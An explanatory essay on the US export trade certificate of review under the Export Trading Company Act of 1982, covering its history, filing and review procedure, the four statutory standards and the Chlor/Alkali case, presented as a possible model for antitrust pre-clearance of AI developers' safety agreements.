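# Export Trading Company Act certificates of review as a model for antitrust pre-clearance of AI safety agreements

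## Why Congress offered exporters advance antitrust approval

The US Congress created the export trade certificate of review in the *Export Trading Company Act of 1982*. The certificate protects the firms it names from most antitrust suits over the export conduct it describes. These firms may be competitors, and the conduct may include things they could not lawfully do together in the US market, such as agreeing on prices. The Secretary of Commerce issues the certificate, but only with the concurrence (formal agreement) of the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department. This is a form of pre-clearance, in which the government rules on a plan before anyone carries it out.

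Under American antitrust law, firms mostly act on legal advice, without advance government approval. They find out whether the advice was right only if somebody sues them.

### The antitrust risk in working with a competitor

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints.

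Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, split up customers or cut output, are illegal in themselves, or "per se". A plaintiff has to prove little more than that the competitors made the agreement, because the court will not consider arguments that the prices were fair or that the deal did some good. Garvey, a law professor and former counsel to the House subcommittee that handled antitrust, wrote in *Exports, Banking and Antitrust* (1983) that agreements between competitors on prices, markets or production "almost invariably" break some antitrust law.

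Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They study the market, the firms' position in it and the purpose of the deal, and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint research project would normally get this treatment. But lawyers face the problem that the category itself is open to dispute. Two firms may describe their arrangement as a joint venture that lowers costs, while a plaintiff calls it a cartel.

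Both governments and private parties can bring antitrust cases. The Justice Department can sue for an injunction or prosecute, and Congress raised criminal violations of the Sherman Act from misdemeanours to felonies in the 1970s (*President's Commission on Antitrust*, *Regulation* magazine, 1979). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a separate and vaguer ban on "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can sue under federal law or their own states' statutes. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone "injured in his business or property" by an antitrust violation can sue for treble damages, which are three times the proven loss, plus legal fees.

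A rival exporter who proves a loss of $10 million in an antitrust suit collects $30 million plus its legal fees. Each firm in an unlawful agreement can owe the whole sum, not only its own share, and a defendant who wins ordinarily still pays its own lawyers. A friendly administration offers little protection, because private actions "are not subject to government control". *Missing the Boat on Export Trading Companies* (Abbott, 1982) made this point; Abbott was a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity. Because of these risks, counsel tend to hedge their advice. The U.S. Department of Commerce's guidelines for the certificate programme refer to the "often qualified conclusions of counsel" about conduct in a grey area.

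### The 1918 exemption and its defect

Congress had tried to help exporters once before. In 1916 the FTC reported that "doubt and fear as to legal restrictions" kept American firms, especially small ones, from building export organisations as effective as those of their foreign rivals, who could combine much more freely. Congress responded with the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which exempted from the Sherman Act an association formed only to export, as long as it did not restrain trade inside the United States, restrain the exports of an American competitor, or artificially push American prices up or down. Members could agree on export prices and divide foreign markets, but the association had to register with the FTC.

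Registration, however, did not give an association immunity from government or private suits, and its members remained at risk of a later finding that their conduct fell outside the exemption, according to *Horizons International, Inc. and Kenchem, Inc. v. Baldrige* (1987), a decision by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, about one of the later certificates. Webb-Pomerene was what would now be called a self-executing exemption, which applied whenever conduct fit the statute. Firms did not have to apply for approval, so they had no ruling to rely on. The FTC could investigate an association and recommend changes, but the Justice Department did not have to wait for that. It could sue an association that did not know it was breaking the law and had never had a chance to adjust, according to *Clarifying Webb-Pomerene Act Needed To Help Increase U.S. Exports*, a 1973 report by GAO, the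 audit office of Congress.

It is hard to predict whether an export deal will affect competition in the home market, and the courts gave exporters little guidance. In 1949 a federal court in New York ruled against an association of alkali producers that had divided world markets with foreign companies. The next year a court in Massachusetts accepted most of what an association of abrasives makers had done, although its members accounted for four-fifths of American exports in their trade, fixed prices and quotas among themselves and made their foreign distributors carry no other brands. It ruled against the factories that the members ran jointly abroad. Golden and Kolb (1983), in *The Export Trading Company Act of 1982*, thought the two rulings hard to reconcile, although only the alkali producers had made their deal with foreign rivals. The Massachusetts judge also conceded that every successful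 export company may inevitably bring its members close enough together to weaken their competition at home.

Most firms stayed away from export associations. GAO counted 57 associations at the peak in 1930, accounting for 19.5 percent of US exports, and 38 in 1971, accounting for about 3.5 percent. An FTC official told GAO that companies constantly asked about forming associations but very few did so. Someone in the chemical industry said, "We won't mess with it because it's too risky."

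It is less clear how much of the decline the legal defect caused. GAO relied largely on interviews and admitted that it could not measure the exports lost. Uncertainty alone cannot explain the fall, because the defect had been in the Act from the start, and registration gave no more protection in 1930, when associations were at their height, than in 1971. The prosecutions of the 1940s may explain some of the decline, because they made the legal risk visible. The growth of service industries may also explain some of it, since the Act covered only "goods, wares, or merchandise".

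The Justice Department told GAO that it doubted American industry was at a disadvantage abroad. In 1977 it published a guide that called the antitrust exemption for exporters unnecessary, because the Sherman Act would not normally apply to joint exporting that had no domestic effect. If that was right, exporters were afraid of suits that prosecutors did not want to bring. But the guide could not bind private plaintiffs, and Golden and Kolb list four cases in which courts had applied the Sherman Act even though the main harm fell on foreign parties outside the United States.

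In 1979 a national commission on the antitrust laws, reporting to President Carter, concluded that the export associations that had formed had in common "the pursuit of traditional cartel-related activities" rather than efficiency or lower costs. Garvey, who quotes this, adds that the FTC had found the members to be mainly large producers of homogeneous products. Cartels are easiest to run for such goods because price is nearly all the members have to agree on. Not everyone accepted the commission's reading, but it left Congress with a difficulty, because the legal certainty that might bring in the small exporters the 1918 Act had failed to attract would be just as useful to a cartel.

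### The 1982 Act

Congress stayed interested in antitrust relief for exporters because of trade deficits, the first of the century coming in 1971. Two Senate bills in 1973 sought to strengthen the existing exemption for export associations. One would have removed treble damages and criminal prosecution, and the other would have barred the Justice Department, in most cases, from suing an association unless the FTC recommended it. Neither became law. In 1978 Senator Adlai Stevenson of Illinois introduced a bill built around export trading companies, which find foreign buyers for other people's goods and handle the shipping, insurance, paperwork and credit.

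Congress wanted American equivalents of Japan's general trading companies, the *sogo shosha*, so that smaller producers could sell abroad without learning how to export themselves. Each *sogo shosha* combined export services in a single company, and in fiscal 1973 the ten largest handled 53 percent of Japan's exports. Congress stated in the Act that "tens of thousands of small- and medium-sized United States businesses" produced exportable goods or services but did not export them. The administration forecast at least $11 billion in extra sales and more than 300,000 jobs over five years.

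About 2,000 export trading companies, many of them small and growing fast, already served American producers. Garvey and Abbott both took this as a sign that the market was supplying the service without help. Neither thought antitrust law was the main obstacle to exports, and Garvey gave more weight to exchange rates, wages and foreign economies. Even a certificate that removed all legal uncertainty would do little for firms that had other reasons not to export, so the volume of trade it produced is an incomplete measure of how well it worked.

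The Act has four titles. Title I set up an office in the Commerce Department to promote export trading companies. Title II let bank holding companies invest in them, which earlier law had prevented. Title III created the certificate of review, which is open to any US exporter and covers services as well as goods. Title IV changed the reach of the antitrust laws.

Title IV, the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA), excludes commerce with foreign nations, other than imports, from the Sherman Act unless the conduct meets two conditions. It must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on the export business of someone exporting from the United States. That effect must also give rise to the antitrust claim. Suppose two American pump makers agree on the price they will charge in Chile. If the agreement does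 not affect pump prices at home and shuts no other American exporter out of Chile, the Sherman Act does not apply, and a Chilean customer who paid too much has no claim under it.

The FTAIA changed little for prosecutors, because the Justice Department already declined to bring such cases. Abbott thought its main purpose was to calm exporters' fear of private suits, but doubted it would, since plaintiffs can usually allege a "direct" and "substantial" effect. Abbott also noted that the new rule protects foreigners. If local producers in another country organise a boycott of an American-owned factory there whose products play no significant part in American trade, the FTAIA may put the boycott beyond the Sherman Act.

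### How two bills became one scheme

Titles III and IV address the same fear in different ways, and they began as rival proposals. The Senate passed a trading company bill 77 to 0 in September 1980, but it died in the House, partly because members of the antitrust subcommittee thought it raised serious questions that they had no time to examine. Early in the next Congress, Peter Rodino, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced what became the FTAIA. According to Garvey, its sponsors believed that if antitrust law was a needless barrier to exports, Congress should change the law directly, without creating a new exemption or an agency to run one. Exporters would read the statute and judge their own legal position.

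The Senate kept certification in its bill, which it passed again in April 1981 by 93 to 0. The House passed its own version in July 1982. The two bills shared a broad purpose, and Golden and Kolb describe them as "substantially the same", but they differed on who would grant antitrust approval. According to the Third Circuit, the House bill would have let an exporter obtain a binding advisory opinion from the Attorney General that would protect it from liability. The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department the power to grant exemptions.

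The choice between Commerce and Justice mattered because the two departments had different goals. In the Act's findings, Congress described Commerce as responsible for promoting exports. Justice prosecutes cartels and had spent the previous decade denying that exporters needed an exemption. Exporters could reasonably expect Commerce to be more sympathetic, but the 1979 commission's report gave readers reason to want Justice to decide.

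The conference committee that merged the bills put Commerce in charge of receiving applications and issuing certificates, but Commerce may issue one only if the Attorney General concurs that the plan meets the Act's standards. Golden and Kolb expected this to give the Justice Department "an effective right of veto." The committee also kept Rodino's title, so an exporter could rely on the FTAIA instead of applying for a certificate, a choice that later held down the number of applications. It dropped a provision of Rodino's bill that would have exempted joint export ventures from the Clayton Act's merger rules. Garvey thought the omission might lead cautious competitors to seek a certificate even for a plainly harmless venture.

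Both houses approved the merged bill on 1 October 1982, and President Reagan signed it a week later. Congress also left the Webb-Pomerene Act in force, which the Third Circuit found odd.

Title III interests people who want rival AI developers to cooperate on safety because the developers' lawyers face the same kind of uncertainty that exporters faced. If competing companies agree to hold back a type of model until it passes certain tests, a court might treat the agreement as a reasonable precaution or as competitors restricting output. Title III is a working example of a procedure that lets competitors put such a question to the government before they act.

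## How an application is filed, reviewed, monitored and revoked

In Title III, the U.S. Congress set out the main steps and gave the Commerce Department ninety days to decide on an application. The department added the remaining details in its January 1985 regulations, which appear in the *Code of Federal Regulations* as *Export Trade Certificates of Review* (2021).

A recent application to amend a certificate illustrates the procedure, which is the same for amendments and first applications. The Association for the Administration of Rice Quotas holds a certificate for rice that its members sell to the European Union under tariff-rate quotas, which let in a set volume at a reduced duty. After Britain left the Union, the association wanted its certificate to cover both markets, and it applied for an amendment in April 2025. *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2025) gives the application's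 contents and dates. It is the official notice from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the certificate programme.

### Who may apply and what they disclose

Title III allows any "person" to apply, meaning an individual living in the United States, a partnership or corporation formed under American law, a state or local government body, or any combination of these. A foreign company cannot apply, but it can be a member and share the protection. One applicant files for the whole group and certifies that every member has authorised the filing.

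The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act Guidelines* advise firms to start by working out who might sue them over the plan, such as a competitor, a customer or a state government. Firms that then decide to apply pay no fee, and according to the agency's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*, staff will help prepare the application free of charge. The agency's *Export Trading Company Act Application Instructions* include a sample application from fictional pasta makers.

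On Form ITA-4093P, the applicant names itself, every member and any parent companies. It attaches charters, bylaws, joint-venture agreements and annual reports, and lists its directors and officers and any ties they have to other firms that sell the same products. It describes the goods or services and the countries it will export them to. For each product, it reports its own and each member's sales at home and abroad over the past two fiscal years, along with its best estimate of total U.S. sales by all companies. Reviewers can calculate U.S. market shares from these figures.

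The applicant also has to describe exactly what the group plans to do, because Commerce can certify only the conduct described in the application. A group that wants to set a joint export price, divide foreign territories and restrict who may join has to list all three. The regulations require the applicant to state what antitrust concern, if any, each item raises. If competing suppliers will exchange information about domestic prices, production or sales, the applicant must disclose the exchange even when it does not want it certified. Such an exchange does not rule out a certificate. Reviewers also need to know whether the exported goods are likely to come back into the United States.

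An applicant may leave out information that it cannot supply, or that it considers both burdensome to obtain and unnecessary, if it explains why. It may also attach a draft of the certificate it would like.

The International Trade Administration's 2024 *Supporting Statement*, an official estimate of the paperwork, put the time needed to prepare an application at 32 hours. That seems low for a large group. Northwest Fruit Exporters, an association of fruit packers and growers, had 71 members on its certificate in a 2025 agency notice. If a group that size were applying for the first time, 32 hours would allow 27 minutes per member to collect sales figures, an annual report and details of the parent company. The agency recorded no other costs to applicants, although the rice association's contact for its application was an outside lawyer at Baker & Hostetler.

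### The ninety days

Commerce stamps an application on the day it arrives and has five working days to check that it is complete. If something is missing, the applicant can fix the application and refile. If Commerce does not act in that time, the application counts as submitted on the sixth day. By statute, the ninety-day review period runs from receipt, but the regulations start it on the day after submission, which can add about a week.

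The rice association's application counted as submitted on 10 April 2025. Commerce issued the amended certificate on 9 July, according to the International Trade Administration's notice of issuance (2025). The timetable below combines those dates with the legal deadlines, which move to the next working day if they fall on a weekend.

| Day | Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 April | Application counts as submitted |
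| 7 | 17 April | Deadline for Commerce to send the application to Justice |
| 10 | 20 April | Deadline for Commerce to send a notice to the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal |
| 22 | 2 May | Notice appears |
| 42 | 22 May | Public comment period ends |
| 52 | 1 June | First day on which Commerce may issue a certificate |
| 60 | 9 June | Deadline for Commerce to send Justice a proposed certificate |
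| 80 | 29 June | Deadline for Justice to object |
| 90 | 9 July | Deadline for the decision; Commerce issues the certificate |
| 133 | 21 August | Notice of issuance appears |

Anyone interested has twenty days from publication of the first notice to send written comments, which Commerce passes on to Justice. Congress called for publication within ten days of receipt of the application, but the regulations require only that Commerce deliver the notice to the *Federal Register* within ten days of submission, so publication may come later. In the rice case, Commerce had 18 days between the end of the comment period and the deadline for giving Justice a proposed certificate.

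Commerce used all ninety days for the rice exporters and for the California Almond Export Association, which applied on 23 April 2025 and received its amended certificate on 22 July (International Trade Administration, 2025). Commerce may take up to thirty more days if either department thinks it necessary and the applicant agrees.

The clock also stops when either department needs more information. Commerce sends the applicant a written request, and no days count until Commerce considers the answer complete. If Justice wanted the information, it must also agree that the answer is complete. The applicant may refuse to answer, and the two departments then decide whether they already know enough. If either decides it does not, Commerce must either ask again or deny the application. The regulations do not limit the number of requests or the length of a pause.

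Northwest Fruit Exporters waited 142 days for an amendment that removed five members, corrected a name and changed which fruit three members could export under the certificate. A later amendment, which let one grower export sweet cherries as well as apples, took 165 days, judging by the dates in PRIA's *Northwest Exporters Now Certified for Cherry Shipments Too* (2026), a summary of the official notice by a service that tracks regulations. Both waits exceed the 120 days allowed with an agreed extension, so either the review period was suspended or Commerce missed its deadline. The International Trade Administration's notice of the earlier amendment did not explain the wait. The regulations do not provide for automatic approval if the ninety days run out.

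An applicant can get expedited review if it shows a special need, such as a bidding deadline outside its control, and both departments agree. Commerce must answer the request within 10 days of submission, and if it grants the request, its decision on the certificate is due 45 days later. The statute bars Commerce from issuing any certificate, even an expedited one, until 30 days after the first notice appears. Had the rice association won expedited review on day 10, Commerce's decision would have been due on day 55, but Commerce could not have issued the certificate before day 52. Commerce may waive its own regulations for good cause if Justice concurs, but it cannot waive this statutory minimum.

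### What each department decides

The Commerce Department's Office of Trade and Economic Analysis analyzes the economics of an application, and its Office of the General Counsel handles the legal questions. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division does its own analysis. Both departments apply the four section 303(a) standards, which concern harm to rival exporters and to competition and prices in the United States.

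Because Commerce needs the Attorney General's concurrence, either Commerce or the Justice Department can block a certificate if it finds that the plan fails the standards. Neither may refuse for any other reason, such as doubting that the plan is good business. If both find that the plan meets the standards, Commerce "shall issue" the certificate, in the words of Congress.

Justice can also change a certificate without blocking it. Under Title III, a certificate must include "any terms and conditions the Secretary or the Attorney General deems necessary" to keep the conduct within the standards. Because of the word "or", Justice can insist on a condition that Commerce thinks unnecessary. For instance, it might want an independent accountant to collect the members' sales figures so that they do not see each other's. Commerce can also certify only part of a plan, or certify it with changes.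 If the result differs from a draft the applicant submitted, Commerce must consult the applicant before issuing it.

Justice can block a certificate by objecting in time. Commerce must send it the proposed certificate at least thirty days before the decision is due, and Justice has until ten days before the due date to object and explain why. The two departments can then revise the certificate to meet the objection, or Commerce can deny the application. If Justice received the proposal on time and does not respond, it is considered to have concurred.

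This rule is in section 325.5(c)(3) of the regulations, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's online copy still includes it. A matching rule covers expedited applications, for which Justice may have as little as five working days to respond. That version was in force in June 2026, according to *Expediting the certification process* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations.

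Title III has no provision for the Justice Department's failure to reply, but the regulations treat a missed deadline as concurrence. Congress required the Attorney General to concur in those regulations, so the Department in effect agreed to this rule in advance. It therefore cannot delay an application by ignoring it, though it can still delay one by asking for more information.

### Refusal and reconsideration

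If Commerce denies all or part of an application, it must give the applicant its reasons in writing. The applicant then has thirty days to ask for reconsideration. It can submit new information and ask to meet informally with officials of both departments. Commerce has thirty days to reply, and it may change its decision only if Justice concurs. After that, the applicant can go to court, as can anyone else harmed by a decision on a certificate.

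An applicant that sees a refusal coming can withdraw at any time before the decision and file a new application whenever it likes.

### Reports and amendments

Under the International Trade Administration's model wording, anything the members do beyond the certified conduct is "subject to the normal application of the antitrust laws". The model also states that the two departments are not endorsing the business plan or its legality abroad.

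Neither Title III nor the regulations set an expiry date for certificates. Within 45 days of each anniversary, the holder files a report updating the information in its application, and Commerce gives Justice a copy. The official estimate for preparing this report is two hours. If something relevant changes between reports, the holder has to tell Commerce "promptly", but Congress did not specify a number of days. A holder can give up its certificate by writing to Commerce.

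If a new firm joins the group or an existing member wants to export another product, the holder must have the certificate amended, not just report the change. An amendment requires the same notice, comment period and concurrence as the original application, but Congress made amendments effective from the date of submission. Treehouse California Almonds and Cal Coast Almond Processing became members of the almond association's certificate in July 2025, but their protection dates from 23 April. Firms that start working together while an amendment is pending are protected only if the departments approve it. Title III does not backdate certificates for first-time applicants.

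Backdating amendments works well enough for exporters who occasionally add a member or a product. But AI developers whose models and safety tests change every few months might have an amendment pending most of the time, and would have to act on each change before they knew whether the certificate covered it.

### Revocation

Both departments are needed to issue a certificate, but either can cause it to be revoked. If Commerce or Justice has reason to believe that a holder's conduct no longer meets the standards, Commerce must ask the holder for whatever information either department considers necessary. Failure to comply with the request, or to file a complete annual report, is a ground for revocation.

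If Commerce still sees grounds to act against the certificate, it sends the holder a letter setting out the facts in detail. The holder has thirty days to answer, and Commerce may allow another thirty for good cause. Under the regulations, failing to reply counts as admitting the allegations. A holder that disputes the facts can ask for an informal meeting, after which Commerce proposes findings that do not bind the Attorney General.

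If either department then concludes that the conduct fails the standards, Commerce must revoke the certificate or narrow it to conduct that passes. Neither department has a deadline for reaching that conclusion. The change takes effect between thirty and ninety days after Commerce tells the holder. A holder that takes its full thirty days to answer therefore keeps its certificate for at least two months after the letter, and the certificate still protects what the holder properly did under it in that time.

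Congress also limited how Justice can investigate whether certified conduct still meets the standards. The Antitrust Division often relies on civil investigative demands, which compel people to produce documents or testimony before a lawsuit begins. In these inquiries, it can send demands to a certificate holder's customers and competitors, but not to the holder if the holder is the target. It has to get information from that holder through Commerce's requests. A holder that refuses those requests risks losing its certificate but does not face a court order. The limit protects a "person to whom a certificate of review is issued", and Congress did not specify whether it also protects the other members.

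A certificate is void from the start for any conduct that the applicant got certified by fraud, so the firms lose protection for both past and future conduct of that kind.

### What becomes public

Competitors and customers learn of an application early from the first notice, which names the applicant and every member and summarises the conduct. The notice appeared 22 days after submission for the rice exporters and 17 days after submission for Northwest Fruit Exporters' 142-day amendment, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2024). When Commerce issues a certificate, it publishes a summary and lets anyone inspect and copy the full text. It also publishes notices of denials, decisions after reconsideration and revocations. An applicant who withdraws in time avoids a notice of denial, but by then the first notice has usually appeared.

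Commerce offers confidential counselling on the application to firms that are only exploring the idea, and it does not reveal who has asked for it.

The information that firms submit is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Officials may not disclose privileged or confidential commercial or financial information if disclosure would harm the firm that supplied it. This rule has exceptions for requests from Congress, court and agency proceedings with a protective order, disclosures that another statute requires and cases in which the firm consents. Commerce may also disclose information if it needs to do so to reach a decision and a non-confidential summary would be inadequate, but it must warn the firm first. The same protection covers people who comment on an application, who can mark parts of their comments as confidential and supply a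 version that the applicant may see.

Congress also allowed for a rule under which Commerce could share confidential information with other federal agencies and the states. The regulations contain no such rule, so a state attorney general who wants more information than the public notice gives has to rely on one of the other exceptions.

Applicants care about secrecy because they have to tell the government in writing which parts of their plan might break antitrust law. Congress barred anyone from using a denial or revocation, or the reasons for it, as evidence to support an antitrust claim. If an application is denied or withdrawn, the applicant can ask for its documents back, and both departments must return them within thirty days.

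The ban on use as evidence covers the government's decision and its reasons but not the application, which officials may disclose in a lawsuit under a protective order. Title III also does not stop the Antitrust Division from investigating a plan it first learned about from an application it opposed.

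## The four standards and how the agencies test for harm at home

Commerce and Justice judge every application and amendment by four conditions, the section 303(a) standards. Congress required the applicant to establish that its export conduct will:

1. neither substantially lessen competition or restrain trade within the United States, nor substantially restrain a competitor's exports;
2. not "unreasonably enhance, stabilize, or depress" US prices for the class of goods or services it exports;
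3. not constitute unfair methods of competition against other exporters of that class; and
4. not include any act that "may reasonably be expected" to bring the exports back for sale or use in the United States.

These conditions protect American buyers and American exporters outside the venture. They do not protect foreign customers, so a plan to double prices abroad can pass all four as long as its effects stay there.

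Most of the wording of the four standards came from older laws. Congress adapted the conditions on home competition and home prices from the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, and a Senate report described the standards as largely "a codification of court interpretations" of that law. The 1918 Act had barred any restraint on an American competitor's exports, while the new law barred only a "substantial" one. The ban on unfair methods came from the statute the FTC enforces, because a certificate would shield its holder from suits under that statute. The resale condition resembles a clause in the Robinson-Patman Act, a law against price discrimination. The Third Circuit, which traced these origins, called the standards familiar matters in antitrust law, but officials now had to apply them to conduct that had not happened yet.

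Commerce must certify a plan that meets the standards, and the applicant does not have to show that the plan will increase exports or provide any other public benefit. A plan that substantially lessens competition at home fails, however many jobs or foreign sales it would bring. A benefit can help the applicant only if it bears on competition. Under the same rule, a reduction in accidents would not help an AI safety agreement qualify unless it also bore on competition.

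### How the Guidelines read the standards

The U.S. Department of Commerce's Guidelines for the programme, revised in January 1985, set out how the two departments apply each standard. Harm to competition inside the United States gets most of the attention. Reviewers look at the plan's overall purpose and effect in the domestic market, which often means studying how many firms sell there and how large they are.

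A plan can also fail if it harms rival exporters, for instance by being predatory or by denying a rival access to a facility it needs to export. The Guidelines treat such cases as rare. An applicant may take sales from other American exporters and hold a substantial share of the US supply, as long as it does so by competing. The standard on unfair methods adds little, because conduct that breaks it would usually also break the rule on competitors' exports.

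The price standard is harder to apply. When firms export more of a product, less of it may remain at home and the US price may rise. The Guidelines accept such a rise if the exports are a legitimate response to foreign demand, but not if the firms are shipping goods abroad to make them scarce at home. The same shipment could fit either description, so reviewers have to judge the purpose, and much of their information comes from the applicant. In *Horizons International, Inc. v. Baldridge*, a suit over the certificate described below, the trial judge, Katz (1986), called this "somewhat anomalous", since an applicant who meant to abuse a certificate would be unlikely to reveal the motive. The Third Circuit later reversed his ruling.

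The Guidelines treat resale more leniently than the statute does. Congress ruled out any act that could reasonably be expected to lead to sales in the United States. Under the Guidelines, reviewers also ask whether those sales might have a substantial impact on the US market. They do not refuse a certificate on the ground that a foreign manufacturer will build the exported parts into a finished product and sell it to Americans.

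The Guidelines add a protection for taxpayers that is not among the four standards. When the US government bears more than half the cost of an export sale, as it sometimes does when buying food aid, an inflated price would hurt Americans. A certificate normally covers a joint bid by competitors for such a sale only if at least three other qualified suppliers are competing for it. Applicants can ask for wider coverage if they can show the arrangement would not harm the government.

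Agreements between a producer and its foreign distributors usually pass easily, as do most technology licences, even those that forbid the foreign firm to export to the United States. The agencies apply a longer test to agreements between competitors.

### The test for competitors who export together

The danger in a joint export venture is spillover, meaning coordination on domestic prices or output that grows out of the permitted cooperation. Reviewers first ask whether spillover is possible, and if it is not, they certify the plan. The Guidelines give the examples of competitors who set a joint export price for a product that cannot legally be sold in the United States, and competitors who exchange information only about foreign markets, such as the names of customers there.

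If the members also compete at home, their cooperation on exports could affect the US market in two obvious ways. They might share US prices or other sensitive facts about their US business while discussing exports. Or they might use their joint control over exports to manage how much supply they leave for the home market.

In these cases reviewers define the relevant market by product and region, and treat the venture as if its members had merged. This is close to a worst case, because the members still compete at home. If the venture would be harmless even as a merger, reviewers can end the analysis there.

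The agencies can measure the effect of the imagined merger with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which sums the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and so gives large firms extra weight. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the current merger guidelines, gives the examples of a market with a single firm, where the index is 10,000, and a market of five equal firms, where it is 2,000.

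When firms merge, their separate squares drop out of the sum and the square of their combined share goes in. For four firms with shares *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

rise in HHI = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)² − (*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²)

The Guidelines describe an easy case, in which four firms form a venture in a market of 20 roughly equal firms. Each firm has a 5 percent share, so the index starts at 20 × 5² = 500. Treating the four as merged adds 20² − (4 × 5²) = 300 points, bringing the index to 800. That is a large rise, but the Justice Department's 1984 merger guidelines counted any market below 1,000 as unconcentrated. The Guidelines conclude that such a venture poses no substantial threat, and reviewers need not go further.

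Otherwise they look at six other features of the market:

- how easily new firms can enter;
- how easily existing firms can expand supply;
- how alike the sellers' products are;
- whether there are large buyers;
- whether the participants have coordinated prices or output before; and
- whether demand is stable.

Each feature affects how well the sellers could keep to a common price. New entrants can undercut them, and a large buyer can tempt one of them into a secret discount. If demand is stable, a seller who loses business can more easily tell that a rival has cheated.

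Reviewers who find a real risk can narrow the activities they certify or attach safeguards. They may also certify a venture in a concentrated market and impose few limits on it, if its other features make coordination unlikely. A venture formed for a single contract, with infrequent meetings, is less worrying than a permanent one.

The departments review exchanges of sensitive information separately. A certificate ordinarily forbids these exchanges unless it expressly allows them. To get permission, the applicant must show that the exchange is part of its export trade and is unlikely to substantially harm competition in US markets. If the departments have too little information to judge, they do not certify the exchange.

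### Chlor/Alkali Producers International

Four large chemical makers faced this test in the autumn of 1984, when B.F. Goodrich, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Occidental Chemical and Vulcan Materials applied for a certificate for Chlor/Alkali Producers International, a joint venture to export caustic soda and chlorine. The 1983 version of the Guidelines formally governed the case, but Katz found no relevant substantive difference between the two versions.

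Producers make chlorine and caustic soda together by passing electricity through salt water, which yields about 1.1 tons of caustic soda for each ton of chlorine. Chlorine is toxic and hard to store or ship, so plants set their output by the demand for chlorine. When that demand is high but demand for caustic soda is not, they have a surplus of caustic soda, and its price swings widely. Exports are one outlet for the surplus. In 1983 the industry exported $144 million of caustic soda, about 9 percent of its caustic soda sales, and $12 million of chlorine, 1 percent of its chlorine sales.

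The members wanted to dedicate set quantities to the venture, which would be the only seller of those quantities abroad. They would use it to fix export prices, divide foreign markets and decide who could join or leave. They wanted to bid for multi-year contracts in Australia, and they expected a new Saudi plant to begin selling on world markets in 1985. Individual members had committed up to 70 percent of their output to domestic use, which made it hard for any one of them to supply a large foreign contract. The departments turned down one request, for permission to buy from producers outside the venture.

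Spillover could occur by both routes here. The members all sold the same two chemicals in the same part of the United States, and each ton they agreed to export would reduce their domestic sales by a ton. Commerce therefore had to study the domestic market.

The two courts describe the geographic market differently. According to the Third Circuit, staff used the central United States for caustic soda and a three-state Gulf region for chlorine. Katz understood the calculations to cover the Gulf region for both products, because it was the only area where all four members had plants. The choice of market affects every later figure. An economist for the traders who sued argued that a nationwide market would have given the members a larger share.

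### The venture measured as a merger

Commerce staff put the members' combined share at 14 percent for caustic soda and 11 percent for chlorine. They calculated that a merger would raise the index by 140 points for caustic soda and 93 for chlorine.

The caustic soda figures fit the formula. The square of 14 is 196, so a rise of 140 means the squares of the four separate shares added up to about 56. Hypothetical shares of 5, 4, 3 and 2 percent, for example, would give a rise of 196 − 54 = 142.

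The chlorine figures are slightly inconsistent. For a given combined share, the rise is greatest when the members are equal in size. If four equal members had exactly 11 percent between them, each would have 2.75 percent, and the rise would be 121 − 30.25 = 90.75. That is less than 93, and less than the 92 that Katz reports, so staff must have rounded the share down from slightly above 11 percent.

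Both markets were already concentrated. Katz gives index levels of 1,923 for caustic soda and 2,248 for chlorine. The opinion doesn't make clear whether these figures include the hypothetical merger, but both exceed 1,800, the 1984 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Above that threshold, the Justice Department was likely to challenge a merger that added more than 50 points. If a merger added more than 100 points and the index substantially exceeded 1,800, the department would challenge it in all but extraordinary cases. Had the venture been a merger, the department would probably have challenged it over either chemical.

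The agencies raised the thresholds in 2010 to a level of 2,500 and a rise of 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and lowered them in 2023. They now presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share above 30 percent, a size that Chlor/Alkali did not approach. The firms can rebut the presumption. The FTC confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as still shaping merger review.

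| Merger guidelines | Threshold | Caustic soda (rise of 140) | Chlorine (rise of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level above 1,800 and rise above 50: challenge likely | Exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| 2010 | Level above 2,500 and rise above 200: presumed unlawful | Below it | Below it |
| 2023 | Level above 1,800 and rise above 100: presumed unlawful | Exceeds it | Below it |

Today caustic soda would face a presumption against it, and chlorine would fall seven points short of one. Neither result would decide an application for a certificate, because the imagined merger is only a first screen. But the certificate Guidelines refer to the Justice Department's merger guidelines without naming a year, so a change in merger policy can make certificates easier or harder to get without any change to Title III. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew their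 general guidance on collaborations between competitors at the end of the previous administration and opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026.

### Why Commerce approved it

Commerce staff wrote that the structure of the two markets suggested "a strong potential for oligopolistic problems", meaning the problems that arise when a few sellers dominate. They still recommended a certificate because they did not think this venture would cause those problems. Its members' combined share was small, the added concentration was modest, and the customers were large, sophisticated buyers. Staff also thought that even if the members acted together at home, they could not set US prices without the help of other producers.

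The index levels support that last point. If 1,923 is the level after the imagined merger, the venture accounts for 196 points and the outside producers, with 86 percent of the market, account for the other 1,727. That is possible only if at least one outsider had a share of 20 percent or more. (If 1,923 is the level before the merger, that minimum is higher.) So at least one outsider was bigger in caustic soda than all four members together, and the same calculation gives the same result for chlorine. If only the members had agreed on prices, buyers could still have turned to a larger supplier.

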